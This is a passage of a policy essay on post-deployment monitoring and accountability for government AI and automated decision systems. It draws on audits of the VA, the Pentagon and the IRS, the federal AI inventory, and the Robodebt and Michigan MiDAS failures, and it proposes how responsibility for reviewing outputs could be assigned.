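The leaders were partly right, because staff also use these chatbots for routine office work, which hardly needs an impact assessment. But OMB's rules apply to use cases, so VA could have classified writing clinical notes as high-impact without classifying the routine work that way.

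VA had already classified another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact. The tool, which VA is piloting, listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note. VA applied the safeguards required for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring and extra human oversight. Most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared were for similar work. VA's inventory also lists a use called "Summarization of Clinical Data" as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Whether these safeguards covered a patient's note could therefore depend on which program the clinician used.

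Of the systems in the three audits, the Scribe comes closest to being well monitored. The inspector general says it has a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns of error, and suggests its safeguards as a possible model for the chatbots. But the review was about the chatbots, and the inspectors did not report how many bad notes the Scribe's safeguards catch. That number would be worth knowing because Fox, Markham and colleagues found many failures in commercial scribes.

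### Notes that nobody could trace

VA did not label the notes that chatbots had helped to write, so it could not find them later. If a widely used prompt turned out to leave out patients' allergies, VA would have no list of the affected records. An examiner also could not draw a random sample of 50 such notes to check.

VA's health system has a database of medical errors and near misses that receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI. Staff might record a wrong dose as a medication error without knowing or mentioning that a chatbot had drafted the note. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

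In 2025 the center asked for AI to be added to the listed causes, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the database, had made no formal decision. VA's AI leaders had not involved the center when they introduced the chatbots for clinical use. The center's AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the office in charge of digital health.

VA's leaders had chosen quick access to the chatbots over safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which is close to the wording of an OMB memorandum. The inspector general acknowledged this but pointed out that the memorandum also requires risk management in proportion to the expected risks.

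The report makes three recommendations to VA's Under Secretary for Health:

1. Review how staff use the chatbots, define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for tools such as the Scribe to the chatbots.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programs, and train staff to identify and report AI-related events.

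The under secretary agreed with the second and third recommendations, agreed "in principle" with the first, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. The promised guidance is supposed to cover ongoing monitoring, staff responsibilities, penalties for inappropriate use, and "transparency mechanisms". Those mechanisms could mean labels on AI-written notes, but VA did not promise labels.

VA made some changes before the final report because the inspector general had issued a warning in January 2026. VA gave patient safety staff a seat on an AI subcommittee, and the safety center planned to add an AI category to the error database. Even if VA meets its target, the full response will come 15 months after the warning.

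The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used standardized prompts that colleagues had reviewed, checked the output against the source material, and disclosed this in an appendix. VA's clinicians could have worked the same way, but the department had not given them tested prompts.

### The Pentagon: seven said yes and three did not know

In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported on how the Defense Department puts its responsible AI principles into practice. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, such as the military services and defense agencies, about one AI use case each. The cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

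EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three said they did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks in the system, and four said they had not.

Some of the projects were at an early stage when GAO ran the survey, between June and August 2025, which may explain why the three did not know. But a team should settle the question before it finishes building a system, because a reviewer will need logs, which are easier to design in than to add later.

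The seven who said yes were describing what they expected to happen, so their answers do not show that anyone has examined an output or has the time and authority to do so.

GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common any of this is across the department, which knew of 378 AI use cases in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would fit a department-wide rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

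A 2021 Pentagon memorandum on responsible AI calls for monitoring, among other things. But in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, stressed that it was only a memo and "not a department instruction". Four of the ten respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the memo's principles. Under a 2022 plan, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out.

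That central office has struggled to do its part. The Pentagon authorized ten posts for responsible AI in 2023, and only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete as of April 2026.

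The department also has a working council where its parts can share solutions, but the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they ran into problems during the gap that more collaboration might have helped solve. The council has resumed its meetings but has no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it must meet, so GAO thinks it could lapse again.

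Filling the seven posts would increase the central staff from three people to ten, reducing the load from 126 known use cases each to about 38, out of 378 in total. The staff could advise on monitoring plans and notice when one was missing, but the services and agencies would still have to review the outputs, and they face practical difficulties. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts from GAO's report that a Marine Corps respondent said tools for responsible AI were unavailable in the classified environment, and an Air Force respondent said vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency.

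Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than deploying imperfect systems. This argument has some force against long approval processes when an adversary is moving quickly. It is weaker against monitoring, which happens after deployment and does not have to delay it. The Pentagon's 2022 plan treats responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, since soldiers are more willing to use systems they trust.

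GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staffing needs. The department agreed to both but had done neither by October 22. That was only eight days after the report came out, so it is too early to tell much about whether the department will follow through. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

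### The IRS: five uses, one with a proper file

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reported in September 2026 on five high-impact AI uses that the IRS had already deployed. They help decide which cases IRS staff should work on (workload selection), using data from the Compliance Data Warehouse, a large internal database.

ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment, and that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. Four had no records of data-quality testing. The fifth had records of its testing, change management, oversight and validation.

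TIGTA's findings concern the data that goes into the models, so they do not show whether anyone reviewed the results. But if the IRS did not record what the data looked like at launch, reviewers will struggle to tell whether later data has drifted. There was also reason to look closely at this data, because the IRS advises staff on its web page for the warehouse not to use the warehouse in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

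IRS managers and data scientists told TIGTA that they had checked the data and found it suitable. They may well be right, but without records, TIGTA could not tell whether the check was thorough, and a new employee could not repeat it. The managers of the research unit in charge of the warehouse agreed that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that they had not made it a priority.

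They also said that, as of July 2026, the Treasury Department had not given them guidance on implementing OMB's memorandum. The lack of guidance explains some inconsistency between the files, but it is a poor explanation for having no impact assessment, because the memorandum lists what an assessment must contain and the IRS had issued its own AI policy in February.

The IRS agreed to both of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had already carried out the one on data quality. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses "as of November 2026", which ExecutiveGov reads as a deadline. It is unclear whether the IRS met that deadline. Even if it did, the assessments came seven months after OMB's April 3 deadline.

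### How much of the IRS's AI the public can see

The IRS had 126 active AI use cases in June 2025, but 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, according to a separate GAO report from March, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop found that the Treasury's public inventory for 2025 listed 61 IRS uses. TIGTA counted 225 in the IRS's own inventory in December 2025.

The public also sees few of the riskiest systems. The government-wide inventory lists only four high-impact uses for the whole Treasury Department, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. TIGTA examined five at the IRS alone, so at least one of them was missing from the public list or not labeled high-impact there. Secrecy may be justified for a model that helps choose whom to audit, because people could use the details to avoid being audited. But it leaves the inspector general and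 GAO as almost the only outsiders who can check whether anyone is monitoring the model.

GAO also found in its March report that nobody was responsible for managing AI investments across the IRS, and that the agency lacked a process to ensure that those investments served its overall goals.

One IRS official told GAO that staff cuts could leave too few people to audit the tax returns a model flags, so the model might go unused. Others expected that fewer audits would produce less data for training models, according to FedScoop. Fewer audits would also make the model harder to monitor, since a completed audit is often the only way to learn whether it was right to flag a return.

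### What agencies reported about 445 high-impact uses

The three audits cover few systems. For the rest of the government, the main evidence is agencies' own reports. The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI use cases, and agencies classified 445 of them as high-impact. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* required agencies to answer a multiple-choice question on whether there is "a process to conduct ongoing monitoring to identify any adverse impacts". The question closely follows the wording of the monitoring duty in M-25-21 and is just as loose, since it does not ask who does the monitoring, how often, or what they found.

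AI Analytics rebuilt the inventory from OMB's data file and sorted the agencies' varied answers into a few categories.

| Is there a monitoring process? | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 40 | 9% |
| In progress | 87 | 20% |
| Not stated | 318 | 71% |

OMB required an answer only for fully deployed uses, and many of the 445 high-impact uses were not fully deployed, so the last row does not mean that 318 systems go unmonitored. VA accounts for 215 of the 445 but had only 138 deployed uses of any kind, according to MeriTalk, so at least 77 of its high-impact uses did not need an answer.

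An agency may also monitor a system without saying so publicly. VA's press secretary told Military Times that the department's deployed high-impact uses are "continuously monitored". In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, noted that VA had published less about its safeguards in 2025 than in 2024. Friedler accepted that VA might be taking the same precautions and publishing less about them, but was less confident in them as a result. VA and the Justice Department together have 329 of the 445 high-impact uses, so the size of the last row depends heavily on how those two departments filled in the form.

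The exemption for systems not yet deployed does not explain all of the missing information. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at high-impact uses that agencies had deployed, and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about reducing risks. A single missing answer put a use in that group, so the share with no answer about monitoring could be lower.

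The 87 answers of "in progress" appear in a file that OMB last updated on April 14, 2026, eleven days after the deadline for agencies to have monitoring in place. Some of these answers may have been out of date, and some may describe pilots. But if an answer was accurate and concerned a deployed system without a waiver, the agency was breaking OMB's rules.

A few entries give evidence, which is more useful than a yes. Speaking to Military Times, GAO officials summed up the general need for evidence as "Show me, don't just tell me." For example, VA reports 98.12% accuracy for a tool that fills in parts of a form about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, and has used it on more than 181,000 forms. If that rate applies to whole forms, about 3,400 of them contained an error. A reviewer could compare next year's rate with this one if VA also recorded what counted as an error and how it chose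 the forms it checked.

### The uses that agencies ruled out

All these figures leave out systems that agencies decided were not high-impact. The inventory lists 110 such uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact. Brookings fellow Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies justified the decision by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to determine. That test, like Canada's, would cover many more systems, including some that pose little risk.

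Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had considered risky under the old rules, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Tools that help FBI field offices triage threats were among the downgraded uses. Eight uses that agencies had not considered risky became high-impact, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

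Several agencies revised their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. They then no longer had to complete the minimum practices for those uses or switch the systems off. The timing suggests that agencies may have removed labels to avoid these requirements, but the deadline may also have led them to check their classifications more carefully and correct mistakes. An auditor would have to read the written determinations to find out why each label was removed.

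The share of AI uses classified as high-impact varies widely between agencies. VA classified 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services classified two of 447. VA runs hospitals and treats patients directly, but both agencies have large health programs, so the difference in their work seems very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

General-purpose chatbots are especially easy to miss. OMB lets agencies report common uses of commercial AI collectively, including writing first drafts and summarizing long reports, but high-impact uses still need their own entries. If nobody notices that clinicians are using the office chatbot to write medical notes, that use can be reported only as part of a general entry about drafting.

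### Four failures with different remedies

"Nobody is monitoring this system" can describe four situations. An agency that confuses them may spend money on the wrong remedy.

| Failure | How an auditor can check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Use not classified | Compare what staff do with the system with the agency's list of high-impact uses | Classify the use, and look again when staff find new ones |
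| Duty not assigned | Ask the project team who will review outputs | Write a post and a deputy into the plan |
| Post not staffed | Compare authorized posts with filled ones | Hire someone, or move someone from other work |
| Work not recorded | Ask for the results of a particular past review | Log each check as staff make it |

VA did not classify the chatbots' clinical use as high-impact, so the duty to monitor it never applied. Hiring reviewers would not have helped much while the department's leaders saw the chatbots as search engines. The first step is to find out what people do with the tool. VA could have done this months earlier by reading the prompts its staff had posted, as the inspectors did.

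The three Pentagon officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems, which suggests that no one had been assigned the job, although someone elsewhere in the organization may have had it. Even then, a reviewer whom the project team has never heard of will have trouble getting the logs. This is the easiest failure to fix, because it mostly requires deciding who will do the monitoring and writing that down.

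The central office's seven vacancies are harder to fix. The Pentagon had already identified the need and authorized the posts, so filling them requires permission to hire rather than another policy or a better plan. An outsider who read only the 2023 authorization would think the office had ten staff.

IRS staff said they had done the checks but had no records of them. This is the easiest of the four failures to mistake for another, because an auditor who finds no records cannot tell whether staff did the work. It is also the one that staff usually cannot repair afterwards. The IRS can write an impact assessment now, but it cannot reliably reconstruct a brief data check from two years ago.

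An agency can have several of these failures at once, and fixing one may reveal another. If VA classified its chatbots' clinical use as high-impact, named a reviewer and gave that person seven hours a day for the work, the reviewer still could not tell which notes a chatbot had written.

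## Who answers when no reviewer was named?

Suppose the benefits agency runs its summarizing tool for a year with nobody in the reviewer's post, and caseworkers decide 5,000 claims with seriously wrong summaries in front of them. When a newspaper finds out, the Director of Claims may truthfully say that nobody reported a problem, the Chief AI Officer that monitoring was the program's job, and the caseworkers that they were told the tool had passed its tests.

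In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Calling the Director "accountable" therefore means little without specifying to whom, for what, and with what possible consequences.

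Moral responsibility for a decision is especially hard to assign in government, even in principle, because so many officials contribute to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Blaming whoever is at the top punishes people for things they could not have known. If everyone is blamed, the clerk who mailed the letters is treated like the official who designed the policy. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether that official had a good excuse. Ignorance can be an excuse unless the official should have found out.

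A monitoring plan establishes who was responsible for finding problems in a system's outputs. Without a named reviewer, everyone involved in the disability summaries can say they didn't know about a problem, and for most of them that is a reasonable excuse.

### Four questions about one failure

"Who is responsible?" can mean who should have reviewed the outputs, who accepted the risk, who could have stopped the system, or who must compensate the people it harmed. The table gives the answer to each question for an agency that follows OMB's memorandum M-25-21 but whose review plan names no reviewer.

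| Question | Under M-25-21 | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who should have looked? | "Agencies" | Nobody in particular |
| Who accepted the risk? | Whoever signed the impact assessment | The Director of Claims |
| Who could have stopped the system? | The agency, with the Chief AI Officer overseeing compliance | The Director, and probably the Chief AI Officer |
| Who must compensate? | No provision | The agency pays wrongly denied benefits to those who appeal and win |

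By signing, the Director accepted only the risk they knew about. If the impact assessment gave a serious error rate of 0.1%, the Director can say that nobody asked them to approve a rate of 2%. The Director has a weaker defense for the missing reviewer, because anyone who read the plan before signing could have seen that it named none.

The Chief AI Officer should also have noticed this gap. Vought makes agencies "and their CAIOs" responsible for putting the minimum practices in place, and the officer must establish monitoring processes. The officer is therefore answerable for the failure to name a reviewer, though hardly for a missing diagnosis. But the officer carries out these duties "in coordination with appropriate agency officials", so those officials share some of the responsibility.

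The agency head appoints the Chief AI Officer and decides how much money and staff each program gets. How much agency heads answer for depends on whether they can delegate accountability. In its memorandum, OMB tells agencies to let their heads "delegate responsibilities and accountability for risk acceptance". The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government staff, took a different view in 2024, after an automated debt scheme failed. It holds that leaders can delegate functions but "retain accountability for their work", and must make sure their teams have enough time, staff and information.

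The Australian view is fairer in a case like this one. If the head's budget cut removed the reviewer, the head should not be able to avoid responsibility by pointing to the Director's signature. The head still does not have to read summaries. The commission calls it "the wrong inference" that a department's top official must know and manage everything.

In the United States, agency heads answer to Congress and the President. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the President. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* interprets this as part of an attempt to clarify who is responsible for what government does. A President can now dismiss more of these officials, but would have to know about the summaries to dismiss anyone over them.

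### What a claimant can do

M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so claimants cannot sue the agency simply for failing to monitor its tool. They can still challenge the decision on their own claim.

A claimant first appeals within the agency. If the appeal succeeds, the claimant gets the benefit, but the agency has no duty to check whether the tool made the same mistake in other claims. The appeal may not mention the tool, because none of OMB's seven minimum practices requires the agency to tell claimants that it used AI.

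After that, a claimant can generally go to court. Judges can set aside federal decisions that are unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", and the Constitution guarantees due process to people who stand to lose their benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision along with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. An error rate would be excellent evidence of the risk, but an agency that never reviewed its outputs doesn't have one, so its failure to monitor also makes it harder for claimants to sue.

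Compensation is harder to get than a new decision. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, does not provide for damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some kinds of negligence, but it excludes decisions that involve policy discretion, and a court might well decide that this exclusion covers the choice of a monitoring plan. When the federal government loses or settles, the money often comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account, so the program that caused the harm may not have to pay from its own budget.

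Inspectors general and Congress can examine the whole system, which no single appeal does. An inspector general can demand documents and publish the findings, but can only recommend changes. VA's target date for fixing its oversight of clinical chatbots, for example, was 15 months after its inspector general's first warning. Congress can hold hearings, withhold money or require monitoring by law, but it depends heavily on inspectors general, GAO and the press to alert it to problems.

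### Robodebt: the people accused had to check the outputs

Two government systems that wrongly accused people on a large scale show what happens when no one is named to review outputs. Both were largely rule-based and did not use the kind of machine learning behind current AI tools, but the problem of who answers for errors is the same. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so a US agency could build a similar system today without having to monitor it under M-25-21.

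Robodebt, which ran in Australia from July 2015 to November 2019, looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not supply more details, the system spread the annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of Australia's tax year, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January. Spread over 26 fortnights, that income would appear as A$1,000 in each fortnight for which the person had correctly reported earning nothing. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme described its rules as "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making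 review body*.

Before Robodebt, government staff investigated such differences themselves, often by asking employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to prove the system wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the letters did not explain how the government had calculated the debts. In effect, recipients had become the reviewers of the system's outputs, but they lacked the information to check them.

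Some front-line staff raised concerns about the Robodebt scheme, but their managers did not listen. In 2017 Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish such first-level decisions, and the scheme continued for more than two years. The government therefore had some ground truth by 2017, but it was nobody's job to collect it and act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments identify important tribunal rulings and tell senior officials about them.

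Outside watchdogs did no better. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that the ombudsman, the tribunal and two other bodies had failed to present "any hindrance" to the scheme. The ombudsman investigated in 2017, but Australia's anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the investigation (NACC, 2026). An auditor who relies on officials' answers can do little against a lie without independent records of the outputs.

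### What happened to the officials, and who paid

The Australian Public Service Commission investigated 16 current and former officials and found that 12 of them had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named only two, Kathryn Campbell (12 breaches) and Renée Leon (13), who had each led the department that ran the scheme. Campbell's breaches included restarting income averaging in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be inaccurate, a finding that applies Thompson's test for ignorance.

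The consequences were mild. The commission could not punish Campbell or Leon because both had left the positions they were being held to account for. For five years, they must disclose the findings if asked when they apply for government work. The recommended sanctions for the four who were still public servants included reprimands, fines and demotions, but one of them retired before being sanctioned. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) explains that the government had to change the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commission could investigate former agency heads.

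The anti-corruption commission examined six people and found that two engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Wilson, and Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled another department while it prepared the original proposal for the cabinet. The commission did not refer either to prosecutors. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* explains that it lacked enough admissible evidence, partly because a criminal court could not use what the two had admitted to investigators. The commission made no finding of corruption against the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme began and later prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

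Both corruption findings were about deceiving other officials. Failing to check the debts, or to act on warnings about them, was at most a breach of the employment code, and an official could avoid most of the penalties for that by retiring. A person who is never told to review outputs would probably not breach even the code.

Taxpayers covered the compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the government paid about A$112 million in 2022 under a first settlement and that a court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the second settlement at A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. The case title refers to other defendants besides the government, but the government is paying. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total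 cost at more than A$2.4 billion, mostly debts that the government refunded or cancelled. People who asked for an individual assessment of their losses should start receiving payments in mid-2028, almost 13 years after the scheme began.

The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. But in March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the deeper causes. The distinction matters for monitoring because a better right of appeal helps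 the person who uses it, while a reviewer might have noticed that thousands of debts had the same flaw.

### Michigan: a human in the process was not enough

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud with no human involved. They then had to repay the disputed benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread a claimant's income evenly over weeks when they had not worked.

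Until the state stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, the claimant was again the only person who could check many of the outputs. The agency later reviewed its old cases and did not uphold 93% of a first batch of about 22,000 automated findings. The full review, completed in 2017, separated the cases by how the agency had decided them.

| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong |
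|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these figures imply about 44,000 false accusations. The second row should worry any agency that cites human involvement when asked about monitoring. Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. But 44% is still an appalling error rate for fraud accusations, and the agency did not discover it while the system was running because nobody was measuring it.

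Lawsuits led to much of the correction that a monitoring plan should have provided. Claimants and a labor union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency agreed to review its old cases as part of resolving the dispute. Another group sued in state court. The state argued that it did not owe them damages, but in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. That October, seven years after it had stopped the automated findings, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, paid with public money as in Australia. It had already refunded about $21 million.

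### When lawsuits do the monitoring

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues that an agency without consistent monitoring gets "monitoring through lawsuits", in which harm to a person prompts the agency to check its system. Caputo expects planned monitoring to be cheaper and less harmful.

The invented plan for the disability summaries supports this. If the rate of serious errors rises to 2%, an examiner who reads 50 summaries a day will see about one serious error a day. An examiner who catches them all will reach the threshold of six in about six working days, and one who misses half will reach it in about 12. The tool will have produced about 120 seriously wrong summaries after six working days, compared with about 10,000 after two years if that is when the first successful lawsuit comes.

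Lawsuits have the advantage that they can challenge the standard as well as the outputs. Robodebt worked as its designers intended, so a reviewer who only checked that it had averaged each person's income correctly would have passed unlawful debts. Comparing the debts with payslips would have revealed the problem, but the reviewer might still have lacked the authority to say that the whole method was illegal. An agency therefore needs both a reviewer and a court, and should want the reviewer to find problems before they reach court.

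Caputo would require an agency to compile a "Model and System Dossier" for the official record whenever it relied on a new AI system to make rules or decide cases, so that courts had something to examine. The dossier would include the monitoring plan, with thresholds for a review, and would identify who owns the system, who can authorize changes, who reviews its performance, and how staff escalate problems. If it named no reviewer, a claimant's lawyer could see the omission and use it, which is not the case under M-25-21.

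In return, if the agency met defined audit standards and had someone independent verify this, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not just by saying that AI is untrustworthy.

One weakness of the proposal is that an agency could name a reviewer in the dossier, give that person no time to review, and still claim the court's deference. To prevent this, the independent verification would have to include reading some outputs. Caputo admits that if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, the dossier will become one more layer of procedure. No court or legislature has adopted the idea, so there is no evidence yet on whether it would improve review or only add procedure.

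Courts would also have to decide what to do about past decisions. If a judge cancelled every decision that relied on a faulty tool, people who had rightly received benefits could be left waiting while the agency started again. Caputo suggests that judges could often leave the decisions in place while the agency fixes the fault, but might have to cancel them if the tool had systematically denied benefits to people who qualified. An agency with good records could limit the damage by finding the affected claims, while the agency with an empty verdict column would have to recheck all 250,000 claims from that year.

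### What 480 failures reveal about who was looking

The two precedents could be unusual. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of monitoring in a much larger set of failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. The incidents come from many countries, and from companies as well as governments. They used an automated keyword search and database fields, such as how each incident came to light, to compare the reports with duties in the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

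| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of the kind the EU's AI Act requires | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| A report of a serious incident to the authorities | No evidence in 82.9% of incidents where the duty was relevant |
| Continuous risk monitoring under NIST's framework | Present in 9.4% |
| Withdrawal, suspension or shutdown of the system | Present in 57.5% |
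| Discovery by the organization's own monitoring | 24 of 480 incidents (5%) |

More than half of these organizations were able to stop or withdraw a system, usually after the harm was done, but the last two rows suggest that they lacked someone who would find the problem. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits brought the other 456 incidents to light.

The figures do not show that 77% of the organizations broke the law. The EU's monitoring duty did not apply during most of the period, and many of the systems were outside the EU. News reports may also omit monitoring that took place. An organization that catches a fault early often fixes it before journalists hear of it, so the database probably contains too few cases where monitoring worked.

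Mumtaz and colleagues put too much weight on their main comparison, between incidents that organizations found themselves and incidents that outsiders found. Organizations at least partly met the EU's monitoring standard in 87.5% of the first group and 5.3% of the second. But the researchers partly judged whether an organization met the standard by how the incident was detected, so the gap is partly built into the definition. They do not claim that monitoring caused the difference, and they warn that the 24 organizations that found their own incidents may simply have been better run. The study is better evidence that outsiders find most publicly known failures than that any particular kind of monitoring works.

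### Is the named reviewer a scapegoat?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has given the best reason to hesitate before writing a person's name into the plan, even though the arguments so far seem to favor it. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the technology and the organization behind it.

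In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators concluded that she had been looking at a phone, but they also criticized Uber for doing too little to prevent the inattention that predictably results from supervising an automated system on a long, uneventful drive.

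The output reviewer is in a similar position. Even good reviewers miss errors, and one who reads 50 of 1,000 summaries a day never sees the other 950. If the agency can blame a named reviewer whenever something goes wrong, it has less reason to fix the tool or the workload. The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* makes a related point about reviewers who lack the time, information or institutional support to challenge a system. It argues that somebody must have the power to suspend the system and must "accept responsibility when things go wrong".

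Robodebt only partly fits Elish's pattern. The two officials whom the Australian Public Service Commission named had run the department, and the inquiries treated front-line staff fairly favourably. Information Age's *Failure of government* reports that one of the two, Campbell, said she was being made a "scapegoat", and that the minister for government services rejected the claim. Campbell had far more power than an output reviewer would, so the comparison with a crumple zone is weak. Robodebt does fit the pattern in that no minister faced a penalty from either commission, although the Australian Government itself says that ministers bore "ultimate responsibility".

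Part of the disagreement comes from confusing naming a reviewer in advance, so that the work gets done, with naming a culprit in an inquiry after something has gone wrong. The Australian commission had reasons to keep ten of the twelve officials anonymous: people could lose their current jobs because of publicity about breaches that would not have justified dismissal, and fear of publicity could make witnesses in later inquiries less cooperative. Those are good reasons not to publish a junior examiner's name, but they don't apply to an internal plan that lets the examiner, the Director and the software team know whose job it is to read the summaries.

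An agency can reduce the risk of scapegoating in three ways. It can assign the work to a post with a deputy, as the invented plan does, so that the public record need not name anyone. It can give that post powers that match its duties. And it can keep the official who accepted the risk answerable for the conditions in which the reviewer works. For the disability summaries, the agency might divide responsibility as follows.

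| Post | Answers for | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Examiner | Reading the sample, recording honest verdicts and reporting serious errors on time | Protected hours, the full files and the power to suspend the tool |
| Director of Claims | The tolerated error rate, the examiner's working conditions and the response to each report | Regular results, including the number of summaries reviewed |
| Chief AI Officer | Making sure that every high-impact use has a reviewer in post | A list of vacancies and overdue reviews |
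| Agency head | Giving the program enough staff and putting things right for the people harmed | Control of the budget and an honest estimate of the harm |

If the plan names a post rather than a person, the agency should record who held that post on each date so that an inquiry can question the right person. An examiner with the power to suspend the tool may be reluctant to use it if the last examiner who did so was moved to another office a month later. The examiner's manager should therefore be outside the claims program, and the Director should have to give written reasons for restarting the tool.

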